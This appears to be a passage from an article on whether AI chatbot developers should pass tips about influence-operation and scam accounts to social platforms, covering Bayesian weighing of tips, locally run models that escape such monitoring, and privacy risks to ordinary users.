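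Suppose a platform's own evidence against an account has a likelihood ratio of 20. If 5% of accounts are fake, Bayes' theorem puts the probability that the account is fake at about 51%. If a developer's tip has already raised that probability to 50%, the same evidence raises it to about 95%. The platform could then act on behavior that would otherwise justify only a challenge, as long as its own evidence doesn't come from the same source as the tip.

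Tips are especially useful against accounts that have done little so far. Meta found more than 2,000 scam accounts by starting from email addresses supplied by the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, an American organisation. Those accounts had mostly used Facebook and Instagram to prepare for fraud, and Meta says the tip let it act before the fraud took place.

However, the agents in The New York Times' report used models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model receives no prompts, so it has nothing to share. A system that depends on developers' tips would miss operators who use these models, and publicity about it would encourage careful operators to switch to them from ChatGPT or Claude.

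Sharing chatbot users' data with platforms also affects ordinary customers. People tell chatbots things they would never post, and a novelist who asks for the diary of a Russian propagandist could be mistaken for a propagandist. Developers could limit the risk by passing on only account names and web addresses, not conversations, and only after their own staff had reviewed the case. Platforms also need to check each tip themselves. Otherwise, account holders have to appeal to a company that has never seen the evidence.
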